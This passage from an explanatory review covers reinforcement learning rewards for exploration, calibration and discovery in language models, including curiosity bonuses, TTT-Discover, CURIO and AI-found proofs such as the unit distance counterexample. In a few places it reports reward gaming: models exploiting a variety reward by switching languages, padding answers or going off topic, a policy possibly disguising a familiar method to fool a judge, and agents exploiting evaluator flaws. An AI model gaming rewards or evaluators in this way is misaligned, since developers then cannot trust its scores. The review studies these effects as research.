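where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the hypothesis held up and 0 if it did not. This reward pays for honest uncertainty. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average, stating 50% earns 0.75, and stating 100% earns 0.70.

Before RL training, Qwen3 overreacted to evidence. For example, a model overreacts if one result raises its confidence in a hypothesis from 50% to 90% when such results justify only 75%. After training, the version that answers without written reasoning changed its beliefs by close to the right amount. Its changes also matched biologists' rankings of which experiments were relevant better than those of any other model tested, although the agreement was weak (rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.37). The leading commercial models in the study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could tell more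 likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but their stated probabilities scored no better than answering 50% every time.

Models overreact to evidence in the study by Igoe and colleagues but leave it unused in the agent studies. The difference probably comes from what the models were asked to do. The researchers asked for a new probability as the evidence came in, and on average every model they tested moved in the right direction after a supporting or contrary result. An agent in the middle of a long task gets no such request, so it has to decide for itself whether a result deserves a second look.

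The RL-trained model also helped choose experiments. A planning method that used the model's probabilities gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best commercial model did when asked to choose. Part of this advantage may come from the planning method, which the commercial model did not use.

In these three before-and-after studies, the researchers rewarded something close to what they measured, either payoffs from buttons or accurate probabilities. They found that such rewards can teach a model to explore more widely or weigh evidence better, but sometimes also to give up too soon. But the critics are concerned with the much more common RL on mathematics, code and preferred answers, which they say makes models less attentive to results nobody asked about. The Qwen models had also undergone post-training before these experiments began, so some of the damage, if there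 was any, could already have been done.

To test that claim, experimenters would need to run the reversed-evidence experiment on one model before and after ordinary RL, with gene names shown and hidden. In the finished Claude agents, the share of runs that followed the reversed data was 35 percentage points higher when the names were hidden. If the gap for a single model were 10 points before RL and 35 afterwards, training by reward would have made the model rely more on what it already knew. If the gap were 35 points both times, the habit would come from earlier training. The experimenters should also count how often the agent mentions a conflict unprompted and then acts to resolve it.

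A base model may be unable to use the tools, as OLMo-3's invalid moves in the key-and-hammer game suggest. Researchers could first teach it the format with a small set of examples, then train one copy with RL and another by further imitation on the same problems. If both copies became equally likely to miss reversed data, the extra training would be responsible rather than the reward.

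## Rewards that pay for novelty or for the best attempt

A reward of 1 for each untried button made a small Gemma model try more of them. RL researchers have added such novelty bonuses for decades, mostly in video games and simulated robots. The simplest kind depends on how often the system has visited a state, such as a position in a maze:

bonus = c / √(number of visits)

With c = 1, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Counting works when there are few states and the system keeps returning to them. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that it doesn't extend to tasks with unlimited states. Two screens of a video game are rarely identical, and neither are two long answers from a language model, so nearly every one would count as new.

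Prediction error can measure novelty without counting. The system trains a second network to predict what it will observe next, and receives a bonus that grows with the error. Familiar situations become predictable, so their bonus shrinks and the system explores elsewhere. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this kind of artificial curiosity in 1991.

Its best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key before scoring any points. A system that acts at random almost never gets that far, so a reward for points alone teaches it almost nothing. In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested a method called random network distillation. One network, whose random weights never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the player has seen. The second network's error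 is small on familiar screens and large on new ones, such as a room the player has just entered. With this error as a bonus, the system scored above the human average and sometimes finished the first level, without human demonstrations.

Novelty search drops the goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who introduced it, evolved simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. When they selected the robots that finished nearest the exit, the population got stuck in the dead ends, and only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. When they selected robots that finished far from where others had finished, 39 of 40 runs solved it. The walls helped by limiting the new places to go, and novelty search almost always failed in a version where robots could wander out of the maze.

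### Surprise is not the same as an anomaly

Suppose a maze contains a television that switches to a random channel whenever an agent presses a button. No predictor can learn which channel comes next, so the agent receives a prediction-error bonus for every press and may stay at the television instead of exploring the maze. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Random network distillation reduces it by predicting a fixed function of the current screen instead of predicting the next screen. Once the agent has seen every channel, it receives little bonus for watching, though a television that never repeated a picture could still keep it there.

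The problem matters for anomalies because noise can be more surprising than a real conflict with what the agent believes. One measure of surprise is −log₂ of the probability of what happened. Any sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, which is 20 bits of surprise. If the shopkeeper's records suggest that takings are zero on one Saturday in 1,000, a zero carries about 10 bits. An agent rewarded for raw surprise would get more reward from tossing coins than from looking at the takings.

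But the coins behave exactly as the agent's beliefs predict. The agent should expect 20 bits of surprise from them, and it gets 20. It should expect only about 0.01 bits on average from learning whether a Saturday's takings are zero, so 10 bits is far more than expected. An anomaly stands out by how much its surprise exceeds the expected amount.

Schmidhuber also suggested rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. Coin tosses never become more predictable, so an agent would get no reward for watching them. An agent that discovered that the till fails after every power cut could predict later zeros, and it would get a bonus for that improvement. However, the bonus comes only after the agent has learned something, so the agent must first spend time on a puzzle that may have no solution.

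### Curiosity in language models

Sun and colleagues applied prediction-error bonuses to RLHF. Their small predictor uses the next token and a language model's internal representation of the text so far to predict the representation after that token. They add the prediction error to the reward only for tokens that were not the model's most likely choice, which are about 20% of all tokens.

The table gives results for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on summarizing Reddit posts. Phrase variety is the share of short word sequences that are distinct.

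| Training | Phrase variety | Similarity in meaning | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.404 | 0.538 | −0.52 |
| RLHF | 0.213 | 0.702 | 0.90 |
| RLHF with curiosity | 0.284 | 0.672 | 0.95 |

A curiosity reward restored 37% of the variety in wording that RLHF had removed, but only 18% of the variety in meaning. On a larger Gemma model, it restored less than 8% of the variety in wording. The reward measures novelty by how hard text is to predict, and an odd synonym may be harder to predict than a new idea in plain words. A string of random digits would also count as novel, just as television static does for an agent rewarded for finding things it can't predict.

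The reward model and the KL penalty discourage such nonsense, but the bonus can still outweigh them. When Sun and colleagues applied the bonus to every token, the reward model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.88 and variety stayed about the same.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes how models can exploit a reward for variety by switching languages, padding their answers or going off topic. To prevent this, the paper sets a minimum quality for the variety bonus. The starting model answers each prompt five times, and a new answer earns the bonus only if a reward model scores it above a threshold based on those five answers. Separate penalties discourage excessive length and the wrong language. The trained model, given different role numbers in the prompt, named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with 18 for the starting model. However, an unfamiliar answer may earn no bonus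 if the reward model undervalues it.

### Paying more for rare strategies

A bonus can also depend on the strategy instead of the tokens. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, give the example of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, where the quadratic formula is one strategy and factoring is another. In their method, uniqueness-aware RL, the model makes eight attempts at a problem and a larger language model groups them by strategy. Each attempt's advantage is then

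adjusted advantage = ordinary advantage / (number of attempts with the same strategy)^α

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose six attempts use the quadratic formula, one factors the equation and one draws a graph. With α = 1, the advantages are as follows.

| Attempt | Ordinary advantage | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula, right (five attempts) | +0.54 | +0.09 |
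| Quadratic formula, wrong | −1.62 | −0.27 |
| Factoring, right | +0.54 | +0.54 |
| Graph, wrong | −1.62 | −1.62 |

The factoring solution now gets six times the advantage of each familiar solution. But the published formula also applies to wrong attempts, so training discourages an unusual idea that ends in a mistake as strongly as before, while barely discouraging a familiar idea that ends in one. If all eight attempts are right, every advantage is zero and training doesn't favor the rare strategy.

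Hu and colleagues averaged pass@k over all values of k from 1 to 64. On AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.1% before RL, 11.6% after ordinary RL and 16.0% with the adjustment. Other gains were smaller. On a physics test, Qwen3-8B scored 36.5% with the adjustment and 36.1% with the best rival method.

The researchers also collected human methods for solving 20 AIME problems and checked which ones appeared in 32 attempts. The trained model found more methods than the starting model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the starting model found two. Four differences in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in eight. The comparison also did not include a model trained with ordinary RL.

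A strategy counts as rare here if few attempts in the same group use it, so factoring qualifies even though it is a standard textbook method. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the judging model can group solutions wrongly. A policy might exploit this by making a familiar method look different, but it would still need a correct answer to earn a positive advantage.

*DARL*, by Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), needs no outside judge. Like MARA, it measures novelty by probability, but it compares the model's answer with a reference answer. After the model has written its reasoning, the method calculates the average token probability of each answer. The model receives a bonus if its answer is less probable than the reference answer by at most a tenth of the reference answer's probability. For example, if the reference answer has an average probability of 0.80 and the model's answer 0.74, the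 difference of 0.06 is within the limit of 0.08. The bonus is then 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.0006, added to a reward of about 0.79 for making the reference answer probable.

Huang and colleagues assume that two answers with similar probabilities mean the same thing, which can be false when a model is unsure. If the model gives the correct date in the lease a probability of 0.50 and the wrong date 0.47, choosing the wrong date earns the bonus. When the assumption holds, the reward mostly encourages the model to reword the same answer.

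Across seven tests of logic, programming and writing, DARL scored an average of 9.5 points higher than RLPR, an earlier method without a checker. The bonus explains only part of this lead. On three of those tests, DARL led RLPR by an average of 9.8 points, but removing the bonus lowered DARL's average by only 3.5. Increasing the bonus's weight from 0.01 to 0.05 removed most of the bonus's gain, and a weight of 0.10 restored some of it, so part of the difference may be noise.

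### Paying for the best of several attempts

Pass@k training rewards a group of attempts if at least one is right, because when only the best attempt will be kept, nothing is lost if the others fail. An attempt earns credit when it succeeds and the rest of its group fails.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and training considers random sets of four. If only one attempt is right, every set that includes it would fail without it. If four are right, only 11% of the sets that include a given right attempt would fail without it, because the other three attempts in the set must all be wrong.

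*MS-TTRL* (2026) describes objectives of this kind as a response to falling pass@k. Like Bayesian Boundary Gating, they shift effort towards problems the model rarely solves. But they don't favour rare solutions over common ones to the same problem. If 73 and −73 are both correct and the model produces 73 more often, pass@k training still reinforces 73 faster, although its updates shrink as the success rate rises.

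Some tasks have scores that vary in size, such as the speed of a program. The entropic objective gives extra weight to high scores:

J = log E[e^(βR)]

Here R is the score, E is the average over the policy's attempts, and β sets how much extra weight high scores get. Suppose a safe policy always scores 0.9, while a risky one scores 2 once in 100 attempts and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Average score | J at β = 1 | J at β = 5 |
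|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Risky | 0.02 | 0.06 | 5.4 |

The risky policy overtakes the safe one at a β of about 4.2. The risky policy is the right choice for someone who needs a single excellent result, because 512 attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one score of 2, which the safe policy never produces.

Training gives each attempt an advantage of e^(βR) / E[e^(βR)] − 1. At β = 5, the risky policy's successes have an advantage of about +99, and its failures about −1. If scores are only 0 or 1, J depends only on the success rate, so J, like pass@k, is the same whichever right answers the policy gives.

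### Training on a single open problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, January 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method built around this objective. Ordinary RL trains a model on many problems so that it will do well on others. TTT-Discover trains the model on the one problem the researchers want to solve, and only the best solution matters.

They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The model writes a program that either is a candidate solution or constructs one, and an evaluator scores the result. Each of the 50 training steps uses 512 attempts, in eight groups of 64. Each group starts from an earlier solution, so its attempts can extend that solution, whereas replay in TAR only protects strategies the model already had. A rule similar to UCB picks starting points that the search has seldom used or that have led to a high best score, rather than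 a high average.

After each step, training updates a small set of added weights, with a KL penalty. The researchers adjust β for every starting point because improvements shrink as the search advances. A program that runs in 1,900 microseconds scores only 5% more than one that takes 2,000, even if saving that time required a breakthrough. With a fixed β, such differences would eventually have little effect on training. A full run costs about $500.

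One test was the minimum overlap problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference between a number in A and a number in B occurs as few times as possible.

Splitting the numbers 1 to 4 into {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, while splitting them into {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces four distinct differences, which lowers the largest count from 2 to 1. As n grows, the smallest possible largest count, divided by n, approaches a constant whose exact value is unknown.

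Any valid construction proves an upper bound on the constant, and better constructions prove smaller upper bounds. A construction can specify what share of each stretch of numbers belongs to the set A. The formula in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives a bound of 0.5 when that share is one half everywhere.

| Method | Training on the problem | Upper bound |
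|---|---|---|
| Best human construction | – | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind) | No | 0.380924 |
| OpenEvolve, 25,600 attempts | No | 0.380965 |
| Independent attempts, 25,600 | No | 0.380906 |
| TTT-Discover, 25,600 attempts | Yes | 0.380876 |

AlphaEvolve searches by prompting unchanged language models with earlier solutions, and OpenEvolve is an open version of AlphaEvolve. TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the human bound. But independent attempts by the same model, without training, achieved 38% of that improvement. OpenEvolve was a weak comparison because its long prompts left too little room for many attempts to finish.

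Later results also show that training was not essential. *HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists a bound of 0.380868 from SimpleTES, which searched with gpt-oss-120b but did not train it. It also lists 0.380859 from a system called Hyra.

Training made a clearer difference on kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. In a competition to speed up an operation from the protein-folding system AlphaFold, the best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip. TTT-Discover's took 1,161, and the best of 25,600 independent attempts took 5,390. On the older A100, TTT-Discover's kernel took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human kernel, although kernels were timed only on the H100 during training. The organisers judged its strategy similar to the best human ones but better executed. On a second kernel task, TTT-Discover did not significantly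 beat the best human entry.

In biology, the task was to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. The best existing method scored 0.64 on both test sets. TTT-Discover, which started from that method's code, scored 0.71 and 0.73. OpenEvolve reached 0.70 and 0.71 without training, so search alone accounts for most of TTT-Discover's gain.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed or replaced parts of TTT-Discover on the H100 kernel task to find out which ones mattered. They timed the resulting kernels with their own evaluator, which gave a slightly slower result for the full method than the competition did.

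| Training objective | Starting points | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adjusted β | Chosen by the full rule | 1,203 |
| Entropic, fixed β | Chosen by the full rule | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Chosen by the full rule | 1,986 |
| No training | Chosen by the full rule | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adjusted β | Chosen by a simpler rule | 1,329 |
| Entropic, adjusted β | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
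| Average reward | Always from scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference. When every attempt started from scratch, training helped little under either objective. With the full rule for choosing starting points, training on average reward cut the time by 4%, while the entropic objective with an adjusted β cut it by 42%. This supports the critics' point that average reward is a poor guide to exceptional results, but also shows that a different reward objective can do much better. The evidence comes from one task, and the researchers say more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

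### Adding curiosity to the search for high scores

An objective that favours high scores can give too little weight to a promising start. Suppose one attempt refines a familiar construction and scores 0.95, while another begins a new construction and scores 0.60. With β = 10, the first attempt gets 33 times the weight of the second. If the new construction needed ten more refinements to reach 1.2, the search might abandon it before then.

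*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a prediction-error bonus much like the one in curiosity-driven RLHF. When the model picks a token other than its most likely one, an above-average prediction error increases the reward and a below-average error reduces it. The weight of the bonus falls during training, so exploration affects the reward most at the start.

They compared CURIO with their own version of TTT-Discover on Qwen3 models of three sizes. The table gives averages over three runs for the smallest and largest models.

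| Task | Model size | Without curiosity | With curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 8 billion | 0.380995 | 0.380932 |
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 235 billion | 0.380918 | 0.380880 |
| Hadamard matrix (higher is better) | 8 billion | 0.581 | 0.605 |
| Hadamard matrix (higher is better) | 235 billion | 0.785 | 0.928 |
| Cell data, second test set (higher is better) | 8 billion | 0.647 | 0.717 |
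| Cell data, second test set (higher is better) | 235 billion | 0.725 | 0.741 |

CURIO also improved results on three other mathematical tasks and tied on one. The paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so the smaller differences could be chance. For most tasks, the researchers chose the bonus strength that worked best on that task with the 14-billion-parameter model, which favours CURIO in the comparison. The strongest bonus they tried did worse than no bonus on some tasks.

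It isn't clear that curiosity helped by producing new ideas. CURIO's programs were generally more varied, but the measure compared their length, number of lines and characters, so a long comment could make a program look different. The bonus may also have a noisy-television problem, because an arbitrary constant, such as the seed for a random number generator, is hard to predict and could earn a bonus without changing the method. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither prediction error nor varied code proves that the ideas are new.

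### Discoveries that the score misses

Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as a solution that scores higher than the best one known. Curiosity can change which solutions CURIO tries, but CURIO still picks the best one by the same kind of score. TTT-Discover also needs a score that rises gradually, so it does not yet work on problems where an answer is either right or wrong, or where no program can check it.

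A higher score may not mean a better solution. The biologist Eric Sun, who reviewed the cell-data result, cautioned that improving such scores may not lead to new biological insights. Ma and colleagues warn that an agent may exploit flaws in the evaluator, so their system checks every new tool before agents can use it.

A real advance can also score zero. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) raises the lower bound on the constant in Erdős' problem from 0.379005 to 0.37912, which proves that no construction can give a smaller value than 0.37912. This narrows the range of possible values by more than TTT-Discover's construction did, but TTT-Discover's evaluator would have scored it zero because a proof of a lower bound is not a construction.

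## Whether systems trained by reward can produce unprecedented ideas

Someone must decide what counts as progress before TTT-Discover starts work, and an advance of any other kind scores zero. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues more generally that nobody can build a creative mind by training a program to score well, because nobody can specify in advance what such a mind should produce.

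### Deutsch's case against fixed goals

Deutsch's essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create new explanations as people do. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that knowledge grows when people guess explanations and then criticise them. Bayes' rule can't supply the guesses. In the key-and-hammer game, an ideal player used it to calculate the probability that the lock had changed, but only because the researchers had already listed a changed lock as a possibility.

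Deutsch uses chess programs to illustrate how a fixed goal restricts a system. The possible continuations of a game form a tree far too large to search in full, and the program must find a branch that leads to checkmate or at least a draw. He claims that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the program's attention more narrowly to branches likely to serve that goal. A person can also play a move because it is interesting, decide not to win, or invent a new game. A chess program can't consider such ideas, and Deutsch thinks this inability enables it to play chess.

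In Deutsch's account, creative thought is also a search, but the thinker invents and revises its objectives along the way, like any other ideas, so there is no fixed test of success to train on. He concludes that developers who want an AGI will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

This conclusion is narrower than the claim that training by reward penalises anything unprecedented. An original chess move or proof would count against that broader claim but would not refute Deutsch, because he accepts that a fixed objective suits a system with a fixed task.

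Deutsch's historical evidence also concerns rewards for conformity. He blames hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis in prehistory on cultures that rewarded people for doing things the old way and punished new behavior. A proof checker, by contrast, gives the same reward for any valid proof, whether its method is old or new.

### Sutton's case for evaluation

Richard Sutton argued the opposite in a June 2026 talk, *AI Creativity and Discovery*. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. Without evaluation, he said, a novelty "flickers away and is lost".

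Suppose a model writes 1,000 attempted proofs, and one of them is valid and uses a new method. A mathematician who reads ten at random has a 1% chance of seeing it, while a reliable checker run on all 1,000 will find it.

Sutton's criticism was aimed at models that generate text or images without evaluating their own output. He described several other systems as already capable of true discovery, including AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof and the programming assistant Claude Code. A Go program receives the result of each game, and a programming assistant can run tests on its code.

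Deutsch also thinks discovery needs evaluation, since he expects thinkers to criticise their guesses. He and Sutton disagree about who sets the standard. In Sutton's examples the standard comes from outside the system, while Deutsch thinks a thinker must be free to change it.

Sutton's argument also supports evaluation in general more than it supports training by reward. AlphaEvolve, for example, evaluates programs without training the models that write them. So discovery could depend on evaluation even if RL narrowed what a model proposes.

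Whether training by reward can produce unprecedented ideas therefore depends partly on whether rewarding results also restricts how a system reaches them. It also depends on whether the hard part of discovery is solving a problem or posing it, because a reward is usually defined for a problem that has already been posed.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators but proved to be strong. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate moves from human games. It then played against itself and learned from the results to judge which positions lead to a win. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have chosen move 37 about once in 10,000 times.

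AlphaGo's search during the game and the judgement it had learned from wins and losses thus outweighed what it had learned by imitating people. Rewarding AlphaGo for winning didn't confine it to moves that people would play.

AlphaZero, a later system, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how it reached superhuman strength within a day and made moves that looked poor by the usual rules of thumb but gave it an advantage much later. It examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, a leading conventional program. This fits Deutsch's description of progress through narrower attention, but the moves AlphaZero focused on were often not the ones people favoured.

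Board games are an easy case for training by reward because a system can play millions of them and the rules determine who won. They provide little evidence about Deutsch's AGI. Halina (2020), in *Creativity and AI*, judged AlphaGo by the standards psychologists apply to animals and concluded that it lacked the ability to work across different domains, an important aspect of creative problem solving.

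### A conjecture that most experts believed

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by choosing a distance that occurs more often in a grid. Each point in a grid of whole numbers has 4 neighbors at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes those 12 neighbors one unit away, which gives about 6n pairs.

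With larger grids and better distances, the number of pairs grows as

n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ doesn't shrink. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

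Each grid point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős's method keeps this number system and uses more and more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved through a sequence of increasingly complex number systems. A theory from the 1960s guarantees that suitable systems exist.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) explains why people had missed this. The natural first step is to switch to one other number system and keep it fixed. Sawin works out that any single system gives Erdős's bound again, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using systems of increasing complexity, but he found them "very scary" to work with.

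OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a special program to guide its search for proofs. The conjecture was in a collection of Erdős's problems used to test the model. OpenAI gave no further details of the training, but developers normally train such models with RL.

Arul Shankar, who studied the model's written reasoning, reports that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample instead of proving what experts believed. The model ran quickly through ideas from many fields, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. If training had taught it to follow expert opinion, it should have spent most of its effort on a proof. But its preference for constructions could also be a habit from training, since a construction is often easier to check than a general proof.

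### How new the idea was

Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". Daniel Litt says the result is the first produced autonomously by AI that he finds exciting in itself. Thomas Bloom was surprised by the result, but less so once he learned that it was a counterexample, and even less when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction.

According to Bloom, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know the relevant theory to make this discovery. If each condition had an independent one-in-ten chance of being met, only one mathematician in 10,000 would meet all four. Bloom attributes the model's success to its superhuman patience and its familiarity with a vast range of existing theory.

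Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But she adds that without that proof, they would have had no particular reason to look.

Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure such differences, based on the hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

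2^k + t

because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits allow 1,024 possibilities, which a fast system can work through, while 40 bits allow about a trillion. "Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, though Gowers would count it as more because it went against what experts believed. He guesses that the whole list of hints would be fairly short, and much shorter than for the best human work on a related problem of Erdős. He would still have recommended the paper to *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

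The tools were therefore known, but nobody had combined them for this purpose. This refutes the claim that reward-trained systems can only repeat what has precedent. If a new combination of known tools doesn't count as unprecedented, then neither does much of the best human mathematics.

One success doesn't show how many other ideas training may have suppressed. OpenAI's announcement includes no comparison with the same model before RL. Wood also points out that a published success leaves out the times AI systems claimed a proof and were wrong.

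The model's argument was also more complicated than necessary. It controlled many primes at once, and Sawin found that one is enough. Other mathematicians quickly took up the subject. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) cites an explanatory account by Terence Tao and a paper in which Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues disproved another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

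### Whether later results changed the verdict

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, which mathematicians had sought for years. Gowers's *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) calls these results extraordinarily impressive, but notes that nearly all the most famous problems solved by language models were solved by finding examples or counterexamples. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) similarly divides AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

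Gowers doubts that the logical form of the problem explains this, because searching for any proof involves finding things that exist, such as a useful intermediate statement. He suspects that language models do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, none of them especially new, until one works. They seem to lack a "nose" for when an approach is making progress. In his experience, ChatGPT often reduced an open problem to a narrower question, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without real progress.

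He suggests changing the reward to penalise a model for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the answer from the literature, which might push it towards a more human way of working. The idea is untested and could backfire. Length penalties can teach a model to fail sooner on problems it can't yet solve, and a penalty for dead ends might do the same. It might also discourage paths like the one that led to the unit distance proof, which experts would probably have called a dead end.

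Two results from November 2026 go beyond examples and counterexamples. The first concerns how the work needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) grows with n. The school method takes about n³ steps. Decades of research had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. With that exponent, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method and 4 for an exponent of 2.

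Half of this result is a faster method, which OpenAI published in October and outside researchers have since proved again. The other half is a proof that no method can do better, and that proof has to cover every possible method. Many experts had expected a different answer.

The second result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude, so a human expert took part. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers.

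Nobody can yet say how original the proof is. A proof checker accepts a correct proof whether it contains a deep new theory or millions of routine steps. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The November results make it much harder to say that AI mainly finds counterexamples. They don't yet meet the test Gowers set in August, which requires a proof whose method is new and surprising but seems natural in hindsight. His example is the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, after which mathematicians rushed to find out what else the technique could do. The Riemann proof can't have that effect until someone extracts its ideas.

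### Solving a problem and posing one

Systems trained by reward have now gone against expert expectations several times, but always in pursuit of a goal that people had set.

| Result | Goal set by people | What experts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Win the game | A different move |
| Unit distances | Settle Erdős's conjecture | The conjecture was true |
| Matrix multiplication | Find the exponent | Many expected 2 |
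| Riemann hypothesis | Settle the hypothesis | It was true |

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that scientific discovery needs abduction as well as deduction and induction. If a shop's till records zero sales on a Saturday, the shopkeeper can use deduction to work out that a broken till would record zero, and induction to learn from past records what a normal Saturday brings in. The shopkeeper uses abduction to guess from the surprising zero that the till was broken. Zahavy grants that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but thinks they can't make the abductive leap to a new theory.

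The main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit turned by an extra hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system trained to reduce prediction errors would have received almost no additional reward for replacing Newton's theory. Einstein instead imagined a person in free fall, who would feel no weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which is called the equivalence principle.

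Zahavy concludes that a system needs something like physical experience, perhaps from a simulated world in which it can act. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply that Max Planck needed no bodily simulation when he proposed in 1900 that energy comes in fixed amounts. They think AI systems may instead lack a physical mechanism that makes the consequences of error severe enough to force them to revise their beliefs.

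Zahavy's own account of the history also weakens the claim that Einstein had no signal to follow. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across empty space, which conflicted with the newer theory of electricity and magnetism, and Einstein found this unacceptable. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could plausibly detect such a contradiction. A developer could therefore reward a system for finding contradictions, but it would be harder to reward it for choosing the one that matters or inventing the concept that resolves it.

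*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the leap into four steps and tests the first two, which are abandoning a default answer and giving a correct one instead. Several models could do both when the stated constraints ruled out the default. But the researchers supplied those constraints, whereas Einstein had to come up with his own.

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) draws a similar distinction in mathematics, between searching for an object of a known kind and inventing a new kind. By 1824, Niels Abel had shown that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves fifth-degree equations, but he had not explained why some of these equations can be solved that way and others can't. Évariste Galois explained this by linking each equation to a group of rearrangements of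 its solutions, an object that no search through known formulas would have found.

Gangloff believes that current systems cannot produce unprecedented ideas however long they search, but calls this a bet that could turn out wrong. Gowers expects any remaining human advantage to be a matter of degree. No experiment has settled the question, and Gangloff's evidence is mostly the pattern of results up to August 2026.

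One of Gangloff's examples also shows that pursuing a fixed goal can produce new mathematical objects. Mathematicians had been trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for three centuries when, in the 1980s, Gerhard Frey supposed it was false and used the imagined counterexample to build a new curve. He proposed that this curve would break a rule that mathematicians suspected all such curves obey, and they eventually proved enough of that rule to prove the theorem. A reward for the final proof would also have reinforced inventing the curve, if a system had tried it.

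### Why good questions are hard to reward

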